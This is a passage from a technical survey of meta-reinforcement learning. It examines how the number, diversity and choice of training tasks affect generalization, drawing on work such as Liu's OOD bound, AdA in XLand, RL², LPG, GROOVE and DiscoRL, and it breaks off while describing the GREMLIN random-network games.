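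They conclude that researchers should include multi-task pretraining as a baseline because it is simpler and requires less compute. They caution that ten tasks may be too few for any method to learn the representations needed for the best adaptation.

### Which part of the gap shrinks with more tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives a bound that separates several causes of the gap between training and new environments ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Then

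training score − score in new environments ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · [√(2D) + √(2·I_shared/n) + √(2·I_adapt)].

The total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so the bracket expresses the gap as a fraction of that limit. If the bracket exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of training and new environments, the same measure that Yin and colleagues used in their penalty. I_shared is the information that the shared part contains about the n training environments. I_adapt is the average information that an adapted policy contains about its own environment beyond what the shared part contains.

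Only the middle term depends on n, the number of environments. If the shared part holds 5 nats of information however many environments there are, that term is 1.0 for 10 environments, 0.47 for 45 and 0.1 for 1,000. But if the shared part stores half a nat about every environment, it holds 5 nats for 10 environments and 500 for 1,000, and the term stays at 1.0. Adding environments therefore helps only if the shared part does not store separate information about each one.

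The last term is an average over environments, so adding environments does not reduce it. It also grows with adaptation. If an adapted policy reveals which of ten equally likely tasks it is for, it carries ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information about the task, and the term alone comes to 2.1. In Liu's version for supervised learning, more data from each environment shrinks this term, but the reinforcement learning version has no factor that does this.

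Neither kind of additional data affects D, as long as the training distribution stays the same. Liu splits D into differences in starting states, in how the environment responds to actions, and in rewards. The last two count once for every step of an episode. The bound is no help on ML10 because the held-out tasks never occur in training, and the divergence between distributions that do not overlap is infinite.

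Liu also analyses training on a broad set of environments and testing on a narrow part of it. That bound, which is for supervised learning, adds up a contribution from every training environment but divides only by the number in the target group. With two relevant tasks out of ten, this gives 5 times the average contribution. With two out of 45, it gives 22.5 times. The average contribution must therefore fall to less than a quarter of its former size before the bound improves, so a larger training set of weakly related tasks may bring little benefit. MAML's flat scores from ML10 to ML45 are consistent with this but do not confirm it, since a looser upper bound does not mean a larger gap.

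### Which parts of a controller to share

The experiments so far treat the policy as one block. Many reinforcement learning systems have two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026), in *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*, share the critic and the early layers that both networks use, but not the actor's own layers. They reason that the critic's estimates rely on signals that stay fairly stable across environments, while the actor must produce the behaviour each environment requires.

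The outer loop applies Reptile's update to the shared layers and the critic. During training, the system also saves each environment's actor and restores it when that environment comes up again. In a held-out environment, the actor's own layers start from random weights, whereas ANIL, which matched or beat MAML on simulated locomotion, still started every environment with a learned head. The inner loop here also trains the shared layers, which ANIL's does not, so the result doesn't show that the features could stay fixed.

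Zangato and colleagues tested the design on an agent that decides when to charge and discharge batteries in buildings. They grouped buildings by their pattern of energy use, held out one group and measured how fast the agent learned in it. It reached an average reward of −30 in about 70,000 steps. An agent pretrained on a single building needed about 250,000 steps, and one that started from scratch needed about 400,000. When they removed components one at a time, they found that most of the gain came from the shared layers and little from storing old actors.

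The meta-learned start beats pretraining in this newer comparison, which appears to contradict Mandi and colleagues. But the pretrained agent had seen one building and the meta-learned agent had seen many, so the outer loop had an advantage in training diversity as well as in method. Buildings are also an easy case for sharing, because they follow the same physical rules and the agent can observe the weather, prices and demand that distinguish them. Zangato and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks whose tasks differ in structure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a shared critic would help an arm move from pushing blocks to opening doors.

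Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, instead separate what the task is from how a particular body carries it out. They argue that ordinary end-to-end training causes a deadlock, because the agent needs informative experience to identify the task but must already move sensibly to gather that experience. The resulting task description also mixes the goal with how one particular body moves.

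ReMAP learns about tasks on a simplified agent that keeps quantities such as position and velocity but has no complicated body to control. One module infers the kind of task, using a prior that lets the number of kinds grow with the data. Another outputs a single number, the size of the next subgoal. Separately, each real body learns a low-level controller that follows these subgoal commands. At deployment the task modules stay frozen, and a small network estimates how long each body needs to carry out a command.

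ReMAP cut the tracking error at the final step by 95 to 99.8 per cent compared with four earlier methods, including RL² and PEARL. It used 38 million steps in total for four simulated bodies, while MELTS, an earlier meta-learning system, used 160 million. Much of this reduction comes from learning the task knowledge once instead of four times. The tests involved locomotion, where a direction and an amount describe most of what the agent has to do. Opening a door involves contact between a particular gripper and a particular handle, so it would be harder to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the body.

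A third proposal, by Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, separates task inference from the policy. They infer the task from the sequence of states and rewards, without the agent's actions. This works only if the reward depends on the outcome rather than the exact action, which is plausible in Meta-World. They also keep the policy's training signal from changing the inference network, so that its description of the task doesn't drift towards whatever helps the current policy. They report faster adaptation and better generalization on ML10 than comparable methods. An inference network that ignores actions could also learn from demonstrations by a human or another robot.

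### Training on invented tasks

If real tasks are scarce, a system might train on artificial ones, as Yao, Zhang and Finn did when they blended pairs of objects. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, do this for reinforcement learning. An encoder turns the agent's experience in each environment into a list of numbers z that describes it. A virtual environment is a weighted mixture of M real ones,

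z = α₁z₁ + … + α_M z_M,

where the weights add up to 1. With a setting β = 1, all weights are positive and the mixture lies between the real environments. With β above 1, some weights can be negative, and the mixture can lie outside them. For two environments and β = 1.5, each weight ranges from −0.25 to 1.25. If the real goals are 2 and 4 metres away and z varies linearly with distance, the virtual goals range from 1.5 to 4.5 metres.

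A second network then predicts the rewards and next states that the virtual environment would produce, and the policy trains on these predictions as well as on real experience. An earlier method generated only the rewards, so it performed poorly when the environments also differed in how they respond to actions.

Mixtures are useful only if the descriptions are arranged sensibly. Kim and colleagues therefore train the encoder so that the distance between two descriptions matches the difference between their environments, measured as the average difference in reward plus a multiple of the difference in where each action leads. They also train the system so that the encoder recovers the intended description from the invented experience, and they use a separate network to make that experience resemble real experience. With a simulated four-legged runner trained on four directions, the encoder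 correctly arranged the descriptions of twelve directions, including those the runner had never run in.

Kim and colleagues report significantly better results on out-of-distribution environments in both simulated locomotion and Meta-World, so invented tasks narrow the gap for parametric variation. Their worked examples vary the goal's position or the running direction, and mixing two environments that differ in these ways gives a meaningful third.

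The case is much weaker for new kinds of task. There is no obvious task halfway between opening a door and pushing a block, and the network that predicts rewards and movements has learned only from the training tasks. It could generate a task with a door in a new place, but it would have no data on how a lever behaves.

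## An agent trained on a very large generated space of games

DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (AdA) on tasks generated by a program that can produce billions of them, while people designed Meta-World's fifty tasks one at a time. Each of AdA's tasks is a small three-dimensional world with its own rules, some of them hidden, and the agent has to find out how the world works by trying things. In a new world, AdA learns by updating its memory, as RL² does, without taking gradient steps.

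### Memory as the inner loop

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network that adapts to each environment by updating its hidden state, which replaces the inner loop. MAML fixes the inner learning rule as gradient descent and uses the outer loop to learn the initial weights. In RL², the outer loop also shapes the learning rule, because the trained weights determine how each observation and reward changes the hidden state. Suppose each environment has two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing, and the agent gets ten presses. A MAML-style agent collects a batch of experience before it takes a gradient step. If the batch is five presses, it averages 2.5 before the step and at most 5 after it, or at most 7.5 in total. A recurrent network can switch buttons after the first press if the reward was zero, which averages 9.5.

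Duan and colleagues tested RL² on larger versions of this problem, with up to 50 buttons that give rewards with different probabilities, and on random decision problems with ten states and five actions. The table compares RL²'s total reward with that of the best hand-designed algorithm.

| Problem | Random choice | Best hand-designed algorithm | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 buttons, 10 presses | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
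| 50 buttons, 500 presses | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Decision problem, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Decision problem, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did best when experience was short and fell behind when it was long. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the best algorithm for the 50 buttons, it matched that algorithm on new problems. The network's memory was therefore not the cause of the shortfall, and its weights could hold a better learning rule than the one reinforcement learning found in the outer loop.

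The learned rule also depends on how long the agent practised in each environment. In a navigation test, the agent trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each. In 1,000 new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, but then lengthened to 42.6 in the third and 43.9 in the fifth. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

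### Worlds with hidden rules

AdA's tasks come from XLand, a generator that *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced. Each task combines a landscape, a game and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with production rules, which specify what happens when objects meet. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. If the goal is to be near a purple cube, the agent has to bring the sphere and the black cube together first.

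The agent receives first-person images and a description of the goal, and it gets reward only while it meets the goal. The generator can hide a whole rule from the agent, or just an object in the rule or the condition that triggers it. Hidden rules make the environments mutually exclusive. The same two objects may produce the goal object in one task and destroy a necessary object in another, so no fixed sequence of actions suits both.

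Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds, during which the agent makes 75 to 300 decisions. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. AdA trained with one to six attempts per task.

A plain recurrent network like the one in RL² could not adapt in these worlds. Bauer and colleagues replaced it with Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps and attends to them directly. In the main experiment, the memory covered 1,800 steps, enough for six full-length attempts. Adding attention over 64 stored activations to a recurrent network recovered most of the transformer's performance, so direct access to past events seems to matter more than the rest of the architecture.

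### Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from. Bauer and colleagues compared two ways of selecting better ones. The first, no-op filtering, runs the current agent and a policy that does nothing on each new task. The task enters training only if the two scores meet conditions that rule out hopeless tasks and tasks that reward inaction.

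The second method, prioritised level replay, estimates the agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible. It keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent only on these. It occasionally tests a new random task, which replaces the archived task with the lowest estimated regret if its own estimate is higher. The estimate uses only the last attempt, so the method selects tasks on which the agent could still improve after it has had time to adapt.

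Both methods did much better than uniform sampling, and prioritised replay did best, especially when the agent had many attempts. The selected tasks became harder during training (for example, they had more rules), although neither method aims directly at harder tasks. The shared part is therefore trained on a selection from the pool that changes with what the agent can already do.

A transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch. Bauer and colleagues then used distillation for the large network's first four billion steps. The network chose its own actions, while an extra loss pulled its action probabilities towards those of a trained 23-million-parameter agent. After this start, the large network clearly did better than the small one. Distillation helped even when the student was the same size as its teacher and the total amount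 of experience was held equal. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks trained from scratch learn poor representations early on that are hard to correct later.

### Thirty tasks designed by hand

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Bauer and colleagues then tested it, with its weights fixed, on 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator and 30 tasks they had designed themselves. The score was the agent's reward in its last attempt, divided by the reward that AdA reached after further training on the test tasks.

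AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80 per cent of the generated tasks. With only one attempt, it scored as well as an agent trained only for single attempts, so learning to adapt did not make its first attempt worse.

On the hand-designed tasks, Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with human players. Both median scores rose over the attempts, AdA's at least as steeply as the humans'. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so a second comparison divided each group's scores by its own maximum. This second comparison shows how quickly each group improved, but not how well it played in the end. The "human timescale" in the paper's title refers only to the inner loop. The outer loop's 100 billion steps amount to more than a century of play at normal speed.

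One task, Wrong Pair Disappears, shows how AdA adapts. With one or two attempts, it tries different combinations of objects and reaches either the solution or a dead end. Once it finds the solution, it repeats it in later attempts and takes shorter routes to the right objects. With eight attempts, its score on the last one is close to that of the agent with further training. Bauer and colleagues saw the same pattern in many other tasks.

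To behave this way, the agent has to carry the outcome of one attempt into the next, and its weights must contain some procedure for searching among combinations and repeating a success, not just solutions to past tasks. The procedure also works on experience that the agent did not produce. When a better-trained agent controlled the first attempt, AdA did better in the later attempts than without the demonstration, although its training had not included demonstrations. It still scored lower than the demonstrator.

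The tests give less evidence of how far the procedure generalizes. Bauer and colleagues made sure that no test task appeared in training, but the hand-designed tasks are built from the same objects, goals and rule language as the generated ones. In Meta-World, by contrast, the held-out tasks can require a movement the arm has never practised.

People could solve a task called Spacer Tool, which requires using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. XLand can generate such situations but very rarely does. Training on billions of tasks therefore did not teach AdA a skill that hardly any of them required, much as a learner given a thousand linear problems along one direction learns little about another. Early tests with human demonstrations did not overcome such gaps either.

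The number of attempts in training also limited how long agents kept improving. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Those trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory improved over sessions of more than 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory alone did not help, because the outer loop had never trained the agent to use it.

### Varying the size and complexity of the pool

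Bauer and colleagues also trained agents on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks, built from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, compared with 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games in the large pool. Agents of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the large pool. The gain was largest at the 20th percentile of scores, where the agent did relatively badly. It was also greater for the larger of two networks, which suggests that large networks overfit a small pool more easily. Beck (2025), in *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argues that meta-overfitting shrinks as the outer loop gets more data and computation.

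The number of world-game combinations overstates how varied the pools are. The large pool has 125 times as many combinations as the small one but only ten times as many games, and the games set the rules and goals. The experiment increased worlds and games together, so it cannot separate their effects. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting once, having found little variation between runs.

The main agent saw at most about a twentieth of its pool of 25 billion tasks. An episode needs at least 75 steps, so 100 billion steps allow at most 1.3 billion episodes. A pool that large mainly ensures that the agent rarely meets the same task twice, unless the curriculum brings it back.

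Task complexity also mattered, apart from the number of tasks. Bauer and colleagues compared two pools of equal size, one with more complex tasks, such as worlds with uneven terrain. Enlarging the network helped less with the simpler tasks. But each agent's test tasks came from its own training distribution, so the comparison does not show whether training on complex worlds helps in simple ones.

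A simple family needs far fewer environments. *MELD* (2020) reports that an agent trained on a single goal in a simulated reaching problem failed completely on new goals, but that training on more than 20 goals brought little further improvement. Many benchmarks used similarly simple families. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulated locomotion and two-dimensional navigation as perhaps the most common benchmarks and also the narrowest. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers XLand's rules and goals in a flat grid for wider use. Its default time limit, three times the number of squares in the grid, is meant to prevent an agent without memory from solving every attempt by brute force.

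### Recognizing an environment or learning it

AdA's two pools are both too large to show where an agent stops recognizing training environments and starts learning new ones. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for this boundary with much simpler environments. Each is a table of states and actions with random rewards and consequences, arranged so that an agent acting at random seldom reaches the best states.

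The generator has each table, so it can calculate the best action in every state, and the outer loop can use supervised learning. Seven kinds of policy, from greedy to optimal, produce the experience, and the network learns to output the best action at each step, whichever action the policy took. This prepares the network for the mistakes in its own experience when it later acts alone.

Wang, Shao and colleagues had to train their agent on at least 10,000 different environments before it learned new ones. With fewer, it identified the most similar training environment and used the skill it had stored for that one. Greater diversity also made the agent take longer to adapt.

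The same division appears in networks that predict what an environment will do next, without choosing actions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, trained such networks on cart-poles, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The cart-poles differed in gravity, masses and pole length. A network trained on four of them predicted those four well and new ones badly. A copy of the same network saved earlier in training did considerably better on new ones.

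The number of training cart-poles and their diversity had separate effects. Training on 16 cart-poles from a wide range of settings gave about the same results as 8,000 from a narrow range, and 8,000 from the wide range gave far better results than either. The network trained on the widest set needed more than ten steps of context to overtake the one trained on four cart-poles.

In a second experiment, networks predicted the next image during a walk through a maze. One training set covered 128 mazes and another covered 32,000, and each set had 320 million images. The table gives the accuracy in decibels, where each extra 3 decibels means half the squared error.

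| Training mazes | Known mazes, after 1 image | Known mazes, after 10,000 | New mazes, after 1 image | New mazes, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18.5 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 32,000 | 16.8 | 25.1 | 16.4 | 24.7 |

The network trained on 128 mazes did better than the one trained on 32,000 in familiar mazes and, at the start, in new ones. After 10,000 images, the network trained on 32,000 mazes was 3 decibels more accurate in new mazes, and almost as accurate there as in familiar ones. It also lost more accuracy when Wang, Chen and colleagues shuffled part of the earlier images. A network that only has to identify one of 128 mazes can still do so from partly shuffled images, whereas one that builds its picture of the maze from those images needs them intact.

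The theory explains why learning takes so long. However much context a recognizer gets, its error can't be guaranteed to fall below the distance between the new environment and the closest training environment. A learner doesn't have this limit, but the bound on its error grows with the complexity of the environment and shrinks only with the square root of the context length. In a fully visible world with ten states and five actions, the bound is 0.26 after 100,000 steps and 0.08 after a million, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Actual networks need much less context, but a complicated world can still favour recognition because learning it would take too long.

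### How a trained network chooses its actions

A network that adapts well may still use a method that works only in the family of environments it was trained on. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examined this inside a three-layer transformer. The network receives a record of exploration in a new maze, followed by the agent's current place, and outputs the next move. A random list of ten numbers represents each place, and the lists are new in every maze, so the network can't recognize places from training.

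In open five-by-five grids, the transformer reached nearly the maximum reward after finding the goal once. Even when the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random moves.

As the record grows, the network's activations become arranged like the grid, and the same position has similar activations in different grids. Fang and Rajan could read both the agent's position and the direction of the goal from them. The network appears to work out this direction and move that way. It does not plan a route, since blocking its attention to the places between agent and goal did not spoil its decisions.

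In branching mazes, the network instead marks its memories of the path to the reward while it processes the record. It then moves back towards the entrance unless its current place has a mark. Only six of the 127 places, those on the path from the entrance to the reward, require a turn into a left or right branch. Everywhere else, the best move is back towards the entrance.

These features transfer to mazes whose places look entirely new, but the methods built on them depend on the shape of the training mazes. Heading straight for the goal would often fail in a grid with inner walls, and going back by default works only where most places lie off the path. AdA tries combinations and repeats the ones that succeed. This behavior could come from a general search method or from shortcuts like these, and we can't tell which from its trajectories alone.

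### When the outer loop continues

AdA's weights are fixed once training ends. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how task diversity affects an agent whose weights keep changing as new groups of environments arrive. Their test world, Banyan, is a grid in which the agent gathers and combines objects to make a goal object without seeing the recipe. Unlike in XLand, the same two objects always combine in the same way, so the agent can store the rules in its weights.

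Seth and colleagues varied the map, the objects and the structure of the recipe independently. When the agent moved from one group of environments to a second, more variety in any of the three kept its initial success rate closer to the rate it had reached on the first group. Only variety in recipe structure also made the agent better at the first group after it had trained on the second. Of the three, only a new recipe structure changes the order of the steps.

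The agent trained on ten groups of games in a row. With 16 maps and 16 recipe structures per group, its success rate at the end of each group rose from 69 per cent in the first to 94 per cent in the tenth. With 256 of each, the rate was 79 per cent in the third group and only 81 per cent in the tenth. Yet the agent's success on the first group, which it had not practised since, rose from 77 to 93 per cent. Seth and colleagues conclude that the agent kept getting better at what the groups have in common but no longer fitted what was specific to each new one.

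Part of the difference may arise because the rate at the end of a group is measured on the tasks in that group, and an agent can raise it by learning 256 combinations of map and recipe individually far more easily than 65,536. But the effect persisted with larger networks, with a transformer and with three methods meant to help agents continue learning. It also appeared in Kinetix, a physics simulation in which the agent steers motors and thrusters to bring two objects together.

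## Learning the update rule of reinforcement learning from many games

AdA's weights encode both a policy and a way of adapting, so they work only for an agent with the same inputs and controls. Some researchers instead use the outer loop to learn only how to adapt. The shared part is then a rule for updating an agent's weights, and every new agent starts from random weights. Everything the agent learns about its game is environment-specific. The inner loop is ordinary training, which often takes millions of steps per game instead of AdA's few attempts.

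Here each agent's network has to build its own features, so the shared part can hold only a method for building them. That method may suit some kinds of game better than others.

### How a rule network trains an agent

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). An agent with weights θ takes a state s and produces a probability π(a|s) for each action a. It also produces y(s), a list of 30 numbers that add up to 1. The researchers don't specify in advance what these numbers should predict.

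The rule is a second network with its own weights η. It reads 20 steps of the agent's play, from the last to the first. For each step it receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to the action it chose, and the predictions y for the current and the next state. It outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ for the predictions. The agent's weights then change by

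Δθ ∝ average of [π̂ · ∇log π(a|s) − c · ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)].

The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if two actions are equally likely, π̂ = 2 with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of the chosen one from 50 to 55 per cent. The second term pulls the predictions towards ŷ, and the constant c sets how strongly.

Hand-designed algorithms fit the same template. A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard one, trains the agent to predict its future reward and sets π̂ to the amount by which the outcome was better than predicted. LPG has to learn both what to predict and how to use the prediction.

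### Differentiating through the agent's updates

The outer loop improves η using the meta-gradient, which measures how a small change in the rule would have changed the reward of the agents trained with it.

For example, a game with one decision might give a reward r of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The agent has a single weight θ and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The update rule also has a single weight, η, and sets π̂ = ηr. At θ = 0, the agent goes left half the time. With a step size of 1, going left changes θ by 0.5η and going right leaves it unchanged, so the average update is 0.25η. Applying that average update makes the agent's expected reward 1/(1 + e^(−0.25η)).

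At η = 0 the slope of this reward with respect to η is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The outer loop therefore raises η, and the rule starts to reinforce actions that led to reward. The slope is also positive at η = −1, where the rule steers agents away from the reward, so a rule that starts out random or even harmful can improve.

With more than one update, the effects accumulate. If G(θ, η) is the change in the agent's weight, then θ₁ = θ₀ + G(θ₀, η) and θ₂ = θ₁ + G(θ₁, η), which gives

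dθ₂/dη = (1 + ∂G/∂θ) · dθ₁/dη + ∂G/∂η.

The factor in brackets carries the effect of the first update through the second, much as (I − αH) does in MAML. MAML uses this kind of calculation to improve the starting weights, but here the starting weights are random and the calculation improves G.

LPG depends on this carry-over because the targets ŷ do not directly affect the agent's actions. They affect actions only when the rule takes the improved predictions as input in a later update and uses them to set π̂. An outer loop that spanned only one update would therefore provide almost no signal for learning what to predict.

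LPG's outer loop differentiates through only five updates at a time, because longer chains need too much memory. An agent in one of the simpler training environments goes through about 2,300 updates, so each outer-loop gradient covers only a small part of its lifetime. This biases the gradient towards changes that help in the short term.

The full run used 960 agents in parallel and about 10 billion steps. Training was unstable without several additions, such as penalties on large targets. Another addition automatically chose a learning rate for each training environment, because a rule tuned to fast-learning agents produces poor targets for slow ones. A person has to choose the learning rate for a new game.

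### What the rule can store about one game

If going right is rewarded instead in the one-decision game, the slope at η = 0 is still 0.0625, so the same rule suits both games. The rule contains nothing about which direction is rewarded, so the agent has to learn that itself.

Suppose the rule also takes the action's name as input and adds κ to π̂ whenever the agent goes left. At κ = 0, the slope with respect to κ is 0.0625 in the game where left is rewarded and −0.0625 in the other. If left is rewarded in every training game, the outer loop raises κ, and the rule itself encodes that left is the right choice. The slopes cancel only if the two games are equally common in training.

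LPG can't memorize games the way the pose networks memorized objects, by recognizing their pictures, because its inputs include neither the state nor which action the agent took. The usual sign of memorization, a high score before adaptation, can't appear either, because a new agent acts at random whatever the learned rule contains.

The rule can still overfit to its training games. Some of LPG's training environments are chains in which the first action alone decides the reward at the end. A rule that credited only first actions would do well on these chains and badly elsewhere. Oh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the rule transferred better when they cleared its memory at the end of each episode, which made patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

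The later rules in the DiscoRL family take the agent's actions as input, along with its rewards and predictions. But the same rule has to work for agents with different numbers of actions, and an action such as "button three" does different things in different games, so a fixed preference for it would seldom help.

### Fifteen toy environments and 57 Atari games

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on fifteen small environments, five of each of three kinds. In the first kind, the agent collects objects whose positions in a grid stay fixed for its whole life. In the second, the objects move to random places, so the agent needs a neural network instead of a lookup table. The third kind is the delayed chains, some of which add distracting random rewards along the way.

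LPG trained agents better than A2C did on most of these environments. A variant that learned only π̂ and used a conventional prediction of future reward did not clearly beat A2C, so most of the gain came from discovering what to predict.

The predictions resembled future reward. In grids that LPG had not been trained on, a small network could recover the true expected reward from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from a standard method. The network could also recover expected reward over shorter horizons, which the standard method's single number did not allow. The predictions converged to almost the same values from different random starts. LPG's shared part had thus learned a general concept that no one had built into it.

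Oh and colleagues then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari video games, whose screens and controls were unlike anything in the toy environments. The agents beat human scores on 14 games. LPG did better than A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham, but worse overall. Its agents learned slowly in Breakout and settled too early on a mediocre strategy in Yars' Revenge.

Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and the agents' settings by their scores on Breakout and Boxing, then applied them to all 57 games, so those two games were not fully held out.

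Transfer improved quickly as the researchers added training environments, and the delayed chains helped significantly. They concluded that a small, well-chosen set of environments might capture the main challenges of reinforcement learning. However, each enlarged set differed from the last in both the number and the kinds of environment.

### Number of levels and choice of levels

In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the number of training levels from that of their distribution. They trained LPG on random samples of up to 1,024 grid levels from a single generator and tested it on four simplified Atari games from MinAtar. Scores rose with the number of levels, significantly on three of the four games. Since all the levels came from one distribution, the improvement came from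 having more of them.

The choice of levels mattered more than their number. Five hand-designed levels from Oh and colleagues' grids led to better transfer than 64 random ones, and on one game, Asterix, to better transfer than all 1,024. The hand-designed levels emphasize randomness and long delays between action and reward, which are rare in random grids.

To find useful levels automatically, Jackson and colleagues measure algorithmic regret. They train one agent with A2C and another with the learned rule on the same level, then subtract the second agent's final score from the first's. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the regret is 0.5. Regret is zero on levels that neither agent can solve and on levels that both solve easily. When they ranked 10,000 new levels this way, the levels with the highest regret gave better transfer than the same number of random ones. The advantage shrank with larger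 sets, which had to include levels with lower regret.

Jackson and colleagues' full method, GROOVE, keeps a store of 4,000 high-regret levels and draws on it throughout the outer loop. AdA's curriculum used regret similarly, but to choose tasks for a single agent. GROOVE and plain LPG trained on the same family of grids. GROOVE then scored higher on 39 of the 57 Atari games and LPG on 17, with one tie. Both scored below the best hand-designed algorithms. On four games from ProcGen, a benchmark with generated levels, GROOVE beat LPG on two and lost on one. Jackson and colleagues had picked games that A2C could already learn.

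Comparing with A2C worked better than comparing with the best possible policy. Regret against that policy doesn't account for how long learning takes, so it probably favours artificially hard levels. Comparing with A2C also worked better than comparing with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a hand-designed algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. LPG's update can represent A2C but not PPO, so LPG may be unable to solve some levels that PPO can.

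### From 57 games to 103

DeepMind then applied the approach on a much larger scale to produce DiscoRL, a family of rules that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe on DeepMind's project page. As in LPG, a rule network turns an agent's rewards and predictions into a loss, and a meta-gradient over a population of agents improves the network. DiscoRL trains on full games instead of toy environments. Its two main rules differ in their training benchmarks.

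| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | Training | Training |
| ProcGen, games with generated levels | Held out | Training |
| DMLab-30, tasks in three-dimensional worlds | Held out | Training |
| Crafter (survival), NetHack (dungeon exploration), Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Held out | Held out |

Disco57 was discovered on Atari, so its scores on ProcGen and DMLab-30 measure how well the rule works with very different observations and controls. Disco103's scores on those two benchmarks are training scores, so the evidence that it transfers is in the last row. Oh and colleagues report that the rules beat or rival the best existing algorithms on several challenging benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used for discovery. The learned predictions captured upcoming events such as large rewards.

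Performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 was discovered on Disco57's games plus others that are more varied and harder, so comparing the two rules doesn't show how much each factor contributes. Discovering Disco103 also took a lot of compute, 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

### Memory inside the rule

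Disco103 separates the shared rule from the environment-specific agent less cleanly, because its rule has a recurrent memory that persists across updates throughout an agent's life. The rule's weights stay fixed, but the contents of its memory depend on the game.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested what this memory contributes in Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. Luo multiplied all rewards by a constant, which does not change the best way to play. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained good agents at multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the range shrank to between 1 and 1,000.

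Luo also copied memories between agents. At a multiplier of 0.001, agents reached about 0.9 of the best possible score when given the memory of an agent trained at the same scale. With a memory from the opposite extreme, they reached 0.53 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if Luo held it fixed. So part of the adaptation to a game happens inside the update rule, and a memory from the wrong environment lowers the score.

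The agent's other components also affect the result. When Luo reversed the controls halfway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the future reward of each action, but DQN was storing and reusing far more experience from before the change. After Luo matched the amounts stored, DQN recovered slightly better. In another test, all 30 of Luo's runs on Pong, one of the games Disco103 was trained on, stayed close to the worst possible score. The first layer of the agent's network had stopped responding, so this failure may reflect the agent's configuration more than the rule.

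*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 in cooperative games, where a partner learns at the same time. Its discovery environments had no such partners. In a short navigation test, the team's score rose by 1.07, but the partner produced the improvement. When paired with the partner's original, untrained version, the agent trained by Disco103 did slightly worse than at the start. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams, both with its own partner and with ten unfamiliar ones.

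In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. This is good evidence that the rule remains useful outside the setting where it was discovered, though the navigation result shows that a rising team score can be misleading.

### Sixteen random neural games

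People designed both Oh and colleagues' toy environments and the Atari games. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) asked whether random neural networks could supply the games instead, which would make their number almost unlimited.

Each game has a state of 32 numbers between −1 and 1, four actions and 128 steps. A network with random weights takes the state and the action and proposes a new state u, and the game moves part of the way towards it:

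next state = (1 − α) · state + α · u.

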